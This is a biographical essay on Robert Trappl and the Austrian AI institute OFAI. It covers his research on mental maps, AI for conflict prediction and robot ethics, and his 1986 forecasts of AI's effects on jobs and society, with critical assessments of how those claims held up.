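According to the final report, the model predicted which buildings belonged together with about 90% accuracy. This figure may be a score like the Rand index, which Madl and colleagues also used. The index is the share of pairs of buildings that the model correctly puts together or keeps apart. If a person's groups are AB and CDE and the model predicts ABC and DE, six of the ten pairs are right and the index is 0.6, although the map as a whole is wrong. The 90% is probably not the share of maps that the model predicted entirely correctly. Because people make slips when they recall lists, Madl and colleagues estimated that even a perfect model could fully predict at most 63% of maps with five buildings and 78% of those with eight.

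Trappl gave the number a far wider meaning in *When robots compete with humans*, an item in the FWF's magazine scilog. "We found that our model can handle around 90 percent of a person's work," he said. The item mentioned spatial memory and navigation just before the quotation, so the wording may be an error of translation or editing. Nothing in the project's results supports the claim as printed, since the model had learned maps of towns, and learning those is a small part of almost anyone's work.

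### Who paid for the research

The FWF supported the project with 258,596 euros, or about 66,000 a year. For a contract institute, such grants mattered more than regular subsidies. In 2015 the science ministry told the Austrian Parliament that it had given the Society 55,761 euros in 2010 and 9,750 in 2014. Between those years the ministry ended basic funding for research institutes outside the universities. The opposition members of parliament Grünewald, Van der Bellen and Lichtenecker (2011) warned in a question to the minister, *Außeruniversitäre Forschungseinrichtungen*, that the decision threatened hundreds of jobs. The ministry's figures cover the whole Society and do not show how much of the loss fell on OFAI.

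European funding became important in the 1990s, especially for work on language. OFAI's *Projects* describes several systems from those years. GIST (1993 to 1996) wrote instructions for official forms in several languages, and OFAI was mainly responsible for generating the German sentences. FACILE (1996 to 1998) sorted financial news by subject. TAMIC-P (1997 to 1998) took up the idea behind Datenbank-DIALOG and let pension clerks query several databases at once in ordinary language. It was intended for the Austrian farmers' social insurance fund and the Italian pension institute.

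In the same decade the FWF paid for VieCtoS, which produced spoken German with suitable intonation. By about 2013 OFAI was starting projects with money from the European Union, the FWF, the Austrian research promotion agency FFG and the transport ministry. Trappl led the transport ministry's project, which dealt with rules of behaviour for robots. Having many funders protected OFAI against the loss of any one of them, but also meant the staff had to keep winning new projects. According to the University of Vienna's undated page *Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, OFAI had drawn partners from 28 countries.

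### Whether AI was still a field of its own

In 2008, the door to Trappl's office had two signs, one for the Society for Cybernetic Studies and one for the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Müller told him that this would have been unthinkable in Britain or America because of the rivalry between the two fields. Müller mentioned the attack on simple neural networks in *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and thought that competition for research money might partly explain its aggressive tone. Trappl said that there had never been such conflicts in Vienna.

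Trappl had always held that AI grew out of cybernetics. He saw AI as a way to model conscious and unconscious processes in the human mind or brain and use the results to solve technical problems. That made it a kind of bionics, the copying of nature's solutions in technology. His view of AI's origins is partly right, because early cybernetics included mathematical models of nerve cells. But much of later AI, including VIE-LANG, worked with symbols and explicit rules and paid little attention to the brain.

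Trappl knew this, and he gave language processing as an example of a return to the brain. Researchers had once designed elaborate grammars and schemes of roles to get a computer to understand or translate a text. By 2008, computers had enough memory and speed to look up how people had translated similar passages. Trappl thought this worked at least as well, perhaps better, because it took more account of context, and he guessed that the brain did something similar. He was right about the direction of the field. Today's large language models learn from vast amounts of text and do without hand-written dictionaries like VIE-LANG's, although they do not look up old translations.

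Trappl was gloomier about AI's standing as a discipline. He told Müller that since 2000 AI had largely lost its independence and that nobody was founding AI institutes any more. MIT had merged its AI laboratory with computer science. In Germany, the institute for applied knowledge processing in Ulm had closed, leaving only a much smaller successor. Its founder, Franz Josef Radermacher, had suggested at OFAI's anniversary, fourteen years before Trappl spoke to Müller, that research on intelligent robots might lead to systems as cognitively powerful as humans, or more so. FORWISS, a Bavarian research centre on whose board Trappl had sat, had also closed. Trappl attributed the decline to changing fashions in science rather than to a failure of AI's methods.

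Trappl's remark was a reasonable description of the years before 2008, though it rested on a handful of cases, but it was badly wrong about what came next. Even in Vienna, Dorffner's unit at the Medical University was calling itself the Institute of Artificial Intelligence by 2022. In 2024 the city gained AITHYRA, a new institute for AI in biomedicine, with funding of 150 million euros, 580 times the grant for the mental-map project. Trappl's suggestion that people might now speak of "application-oriented" knowledge processing has held up better, since AITHYRA also applies AI to another science.

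### OFAI in 2026

OFAI remained small. In 2026 its *People* page listed 15 names, including three associate researchers. Trappl was still director, 42 years after the founding. His deputy was Brigitte Krenn, a specialist in language processing and in communication between people and machines. Madl and Petta were also still on the staff.

Language had become OFAI's largest research area. The staff studied grammar, Arabic and other dialects, and speech recognition, and one researcher worked on synthesising dialects and animal sounds. Others worked on software agents, social robots and machine learning. OFAI planned a small meeting for March 2026 on the future of computational linguistics in the age of large language models. The question was pressing for the institute, which had begun with hand-written tests for German verbs. Trappl, who turned 87 that year, was due to give the Heinz von Foerster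 Lecture in September, on AI and consciousness.

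## Journals, books, public views and honours, 1980 to 2026

Alongside his work at the institute, Trappl edited two journals and a long series of books. An American publisher asked him to take over the *Journal of Cybernetics*, which he renamed *Cybernetics and Systems*, its title since 1980. He said in the Trappl and Müller interview that he wanted systems researchers to feel they could publish in it. By 2008, as far as he could remember, it had grown from four issues a year to about ten.

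The other journal, *Applied Artificial Intelligence*, began in 1987. Aarhus University introduced Trappl as editor-in-chief of both journals in 2018, and OFAI's profile of him still listed both posts in July 2026. That profile may be out of date, since it also describes the MBA he took in 2012 as quite recent, so he may have handed over one or both journals.

OFAI credits him with more than 180 articles and 35 books as author or editor. The books include *Agent Culture* (2004), on software agents that deal with people from different cultures, and a German textbook on science and medicine that had reached its twelfth edition by 2014.

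### What AI would do to society

In the introduction to *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986), Trappl wrote that after several years in AI he had become "more and more troubled" about what the research might lead to. A growing number of his colleagues worked for defence agencies. Some wondered whether their position was uncomfortably close to that of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb.

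Trappl asked the science ministry to pay for a study, and it agreed. He knew both Heinz Fischer, now the minister, who had led the drafting group on university reform, and Norbert Rozsenich, who ran the research section. In August 1983 the Society held a three-day meeting with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna that brought together scientists from East and West. The participants wrote their contributions beforehand, and IIASA published them as *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983).

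The organisers had invited twelve AI researchers from nine countries, among them the Soviet Union and both German states. They asked each one what AI would achieve within ten years, how it would affect society and the economy, and which research deserved support. Eight of the twelve have papers in the book. Trappl admitted that inviting only AI researchers risked leaving things out, and planned a second conference with sociologists, political scientists and decision makers.

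The contributors disagreed about jobs. Makoto Nagao of Japan expected intelligent systems to create many more jobs than they destroyed. Margaret Boden thought it unclear whether enough new jobs would appear, because AI could enter any work that did not depend on personal contact. The American Nils Nilsson asked what was so bad about unemployment if people had another source of income. He favoured schemes such as a national fund that would borrow from the central bank, invest in automated industries and pay the profits to everyone as dividends.

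In his own overview chapter, Trappl thought new technology would very probably not create as many jobs as it removed. He cited American forecasts for 1982 to 1995, which had the number of computer programmers growing by 77% and the number of building custodians by 28%. Because there were already ten times as many custodians, this meant 205,000 new jobs for programmers and 779,000 for custodians, who earned 69% of the average wage. The ten occupations with the fastest growth rates accounted for only about 4% of all the new jobs. These figures support his point that many of the new jobs would be poor ones, but not his view that there would be too few of them, since total employment was forecast to rise by 25.6 million over the same period.

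Trappl took his estimate of job losses from Wassily Leontief, who had taught him at the IHS twenty years earlier. Leontief and Faye Duchin estimated that rapid automation could eliminate 20 million American jobs by 2000, or 11% of those that would otherwise exist. The large-scale unemployment Trappl feared had not arrived by then. American unemployment in 2000 was about 4%, though this does not strictly refute an estimate of how many more jobs there would have been without automation.

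He was more accurate about which workers would lose their jobs first. Robots still lacked good sight, hearing and coordination, so he thought office workers might lose their jobs before manual workers did. He quoted the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's remark that a professor was easier to replace than a dredger operator, and added that most professors, himself included, luckily had tenure. He expected robots to put spare tyres into car boots long before they could trim the bushes in a park, and forty years later people still do most of that trimming, although programs now write text and software.

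Boden hoped that AI would be the Westerner's "mango tree", because in Tahiti, she wrote, fruit was so plentiful that people had time for dancing, children and friends. Trappl doubted that the change would be so pleasant. He cited the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who held that work is part of a person's identity and that even well-used leisure cannot easily replace it. Jahoda had studied the unemployed of Marienthal, an Austrian factory village, with Paul Lazarsfeld, another of Trappl's teachers.

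Several of his other predictions were right in substance but far too early:

- **Surveillance.** Computers would analyse the pictures from cameras in streets, banks and underground stations and trace where individuals went and with whom. Trappl expected this to make powerful people more powerful.
- **Medicine.** He did not think computers would replace doctors, but expected patients to consult medical programs at home and doctors to lose influence as a result. He gave this five years.
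- **The dead.** A program that had built up a model of its user could go on talking in that person's manner after death, perhaps within ten years. Relatives could even edit the result and turn a fascist father into a convincing liberal.

Trappl was wrong about trade. He cited a cost comparison and expected robots to become cheaper than workers, even in poor countries, from about 1985, which would lead Western companies to bring their factories home. Over the next two decades, those companies instead moved much more production to China and other low-wage countries. The comparison didn't account for how little factory work robots could do at the time.

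Trappl knew that timing was the weak point of such forecasts. In a German chapter of the same year, *Zukunft und Auswirkungen der Artificial Intelligence* ("The future and effects of AI"), he discussed Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important mathematical theorem. By 1986 chess programs played at master strength and other programs had found and proved theorems, so Trappl considered the predictions partly fulfilled but very premature. He thought this was partly because Simon and Newell had expected AI's first successes to attract a flood of researchers and money. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997.

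### How the public might turn against AI

Trappl's overview ends with a list of things that could still change the effects of AI, beginning with researchers' sense of responsibility. He wrote that there were topics on which he would refuse to cooperate, but he did not name them.

In many parts of Europe, the green movement opposed high technology, including seemingly harmless devices such as microcomputers. Trappl warned that the public might favour restrictive laws if it saw no benefit in AI, and added that there might really not be enough benefits. He also expected unions to matter. They could protect employees from the drawbacks of AI, but they might block it for reasons of their own, and he feared that they would not support an income independent of work.

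In September 1986 he spoke on the subject to AI researchers at a joint German and Austrian conference in Lower Austria. His lecture, *AI – Nie!* (1986) ("AI – Never!"), fills the first sixteen pages of the proceedings, Rollinger and Horn's *GWAI-86 und 2. Österreichische Artificial-Intelligence-Tagung* (1986). In the subtitle he called it an essay on a probable future reaction of the public. This was a stronger claim than in the overview, where he had written only that people might favour restrictions.

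Restrictive laws did eventually come, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But lawmakers passed that act when AI was already in very wide use, and it bans only a few practices outright. So far the public has demanded rules more than it has said "never".

### Actors, personalities and emotions

In the 1990s Trappl turned to animated characters. He and Paolo Petta of OFAI edited *Creating Personalities for Synthetic Actors* (1997), a book on how to give such characters consistent personalities so that they could act believably in unscripted situations. Contributors included Norman Badler, who worked on computer animation of the human figure, and Barbara Hayes-Roth, whose group at Stanford built characters that improvised.

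According to OFAI, Trappl took courses in mime, improvisation and contemporary dance from the 1970s on, and he still performed on stage in his seventies.

*Emotions in Humans and Artifacts* (2003), which he edited with Petta and Sabine Payr, brought together brain researchers, psychologists, and people who built robots and software. Edmund Rolls wrote on the functions of emotion in the brain, and Rosalind Picard of MIT asked what it would mean for a computer to "have" emotions. Simon had argued long before that anyone with several goals must be able to drop one when something more urgent happens, which is one reason a machine might need something like emotions. A household robot carrying tea when a child falls should stop at once, without first comparing all its plans, and fear interrupts people in much the same way.

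Trappl said that rationality and emotionality are partners that depend on each other, according to a speaker's page of the GlobArt Academy. He therefore wanted models of the mind to include emotional processes as well as reasoning. Such a model can show that emotions are useful for controlling behaviour without showing that the machine feels anything.

### Can AI help to prevent wars?

Trappl's interest in peace research also went back to 1986. Military work on AI worried him for practical reasons. He thought an enemy who knew the rules in a weapon's expert system, and had faster computers, could predict what the weapon would do. He also thought nobody could remove all the errors from such complicated programs, and a battle would leave no time to correct those that remained.

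Trappl suggested three joint projects for the two Cold War blocs, which he also set out in *Reducing International Tension and Improving Mutual Understanding Through Artificial Intelligence* (1986). American and Soviet researchers would write a program to translate between Russian and English, for use even on the "hot line" between the two governments. They would build a shared network of concepts, which would reveal where their views of the world differed. They would also study past crises and develop an expert system for handling new ones. He himself called the last idea naive, but asked how wise it was to build an expert system for a cruise missile instead.

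The third project became a line of research at OFAI from 1992. By then the Cold War was over, and Trappl's team had replaced its plan to write rules by hand with programs that looked for patterns in databases of past conflicts. Trappl, Johannes Fürnkranz and Johann Petrak presented the approach as *Digging for Peace* at the European AI conference in Budapest in 1996.

OFAI's *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars* describes a later and larger project, which Trappl also led. The project used Confman, a database developed under the political scientist Jacob Bercovitch in New Zealand. The team extended it from 1995 to 2000, and it then covered 333 conflicts and 5,066 attempts to manage them, for example by mediation. The task was to predict whether an attempt had succeeded from 218 variables describing its circumstances.

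One method was the decision tree, a series of questions that sorts cases into ever more uniform groups. Programs commonly choose each question with the entropy measure that Trappl had used in his pointing study. Suppose that 50 out of 100 attempts succeeded. The uncertainty about the outcome is then 1 bit. The program might compare two invented questions, each of which divides the attempts into two groups of 50:

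| Question | Successes if yes | Successes if no | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there already a ceasefire? | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.72 |
| Did the parties share a border? | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.97 |

The program first splits the cases by the ceasefire question, because the answer removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty and the other question removes only 0.03. It then repeats the search for the most informative question within each group. A diplomat can easily read the finished tree and see which circumstances were associated with success.

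The team also trained neural networks with several layers, which don't have the limits Minsky and Papert had found in simpler networks. Such networks can learn how circumstances combine, for instance that a powerful mediator helps only in a short conflict, while a linear method adds up the separate influences. The networks predicted outcomes significantly better than chance but differed little from the linear methods. Either combinations of circumstances matter less than one might think, or there were too few cases to learn them from.

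Both the trees and the networks predicted outcomes better for 1990 to 2000 than for the years before. The end of the Cold War may have made mediation more regular, or recent conflicts may have been better recorded.

The team began developing a program for decision makers in a crisis that found the five most similar cases in the database. The user could then look up what had worked in those cases and how they differed from the present one. OFAI reported that political scientists seemed to like the program, but experts had yet to test whether it was useful.

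OFAI also claimed that decision trees could guide decision makers to more successful actions, which goes further than the method allows. A tree finds circumstances that accompany success but may not cause it. If senior mediators take on only conflicts that are nearly settled, the tree will link senior mediators with success, but sending one into a hopeless war will achieve nothing. There were also about fifteen attempts per conflict, and attempts in the same war have much in common, so there are fewer independent cases than attempts. A program trained on fourteen attempts from one war may predict the fifteenth well and still fail on a new war. "Better than chance" can be a low standard, and OFAI's summary gives no accuracy figures.

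The project led to a two-day workshop in Vienna with 14 scientists, half of them from the United States, and then to *Programming for Peace* (2006). Researchers from six countries wrote about conflict databases, statistical analysis and simulation. Trappl wanted to know whether AI could do more than make warfare "efficient". This work suggests that it could at least help scholars compare conflicts, though nobody has shown that it prevented one.

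### Ethics for robots

Around 2013 Trappl turned to machines in the home. He edited *Your Virtual Butler* (2013), and OFAI was working on robots for people with special needs. A robot that looks after someone will sometimes have to choose between obeying and protecting that person. *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015) addressed this problem, with contributors including the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson.

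Trappl's own chapter has the subtitle "From Asimov's Laws to Principlism, from Assistive Robots to Self-Driving Cars", which names two ways of building such a system. The novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three ranked laws. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Principlism comes from medical ethics, a natural source for Trappl, who had spent his career in a medical faculty. Its four principles are that doctors should respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be fair, and none automatically outranks the rest.

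The two approaches differ when a patient refuses a pill. Under Asimov's laws, preventing harm always comes before obeying, so the robot would have to insist even on a vitamin tablet. A robot built on principlism could weigh the harm of a missed pill against the patient's wishes. Suppose its designers assign a penalty of 2 to overriding the patient, 1 to missing a vitamin tablet and 5 to missing a heart drug. The robot then accepts a refusal of the vitamin but calls a nurse if the patient refuses the heart drug.

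An obvious objection is that the four principles do not determine the numbers. If a designer raises the penalty for overriding the patient from 2 to 6, the robot will accept both refusals while following the same principles. The Andersons responded by having a program learn the balance from cases on which ethicists agree. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but it helps least in the cases people worry about, where ethicists disagree.

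### Public statements since 2018

Trappl continued to speak in public into his eighties. He was a keynote speaker at the 2018 Robo-Philosophy conference. In October 2020 he gave a keynote on AI's past, present and "potential impacts" at an Austrian Academy of Sciences conference on AI and human enhancement (OFAI, 2020). The keynote's title was similar to that of his 1986 book.

On 28 September 2023 he gave a keynote at the Internet Summit Austria, the conference of the country's internet providers. According to OFAI's *Robert Trappl delivers ISA 2023 keynote* (2023), the talk was part of a session on turning technical advances into human ones, and he then joined a panel with speakers from research and business. He took a similar view in scilog, where he thought that intelligent systems would carry out many processes in future and that the question was how people would use them. This is a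 shorter, milder version of the position in his 1986 overview, which also warned about weapons and surveillance.

OFAI announced his Heinz von Foerster Lecture, "KI und Bewußtsein" ("AI and consciousness"), for 16 September 2026, but did not outline his argument. He had long taught the subject, including a course at the Medical University on consciousness in humans and robots. According to OFAI, he held that introspection and the other ways of studying the mind must eventually lead to the same results. This is hard to apply to machines, because a language model trained on human writing can fluently describe an inner life whether or not it has one.

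### Honours

Trappl is an honorary member or fellow of the American Society for Cybernetics, the German Society for Cybernetics, the United Kingdom Systems Society and the IFSR. He is also a full member of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts. OFAI gives no years for these honours. Trappl was a founder and former president of the IFSR, so the other societies' honours are better evidence of his standing abroad.

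In 2012 the International Academy for Systems and Cybernetic Sciences (IASCYS), an honour society that the IFSR had set up two years earlier, elected Trappl president. It re-elected him in April 2014 for four years, according to OFAI (2014). His vice-presidents were Ranulph Glanville from England, Jifa Gu from China and Matjaz Mulej from Slovenia.
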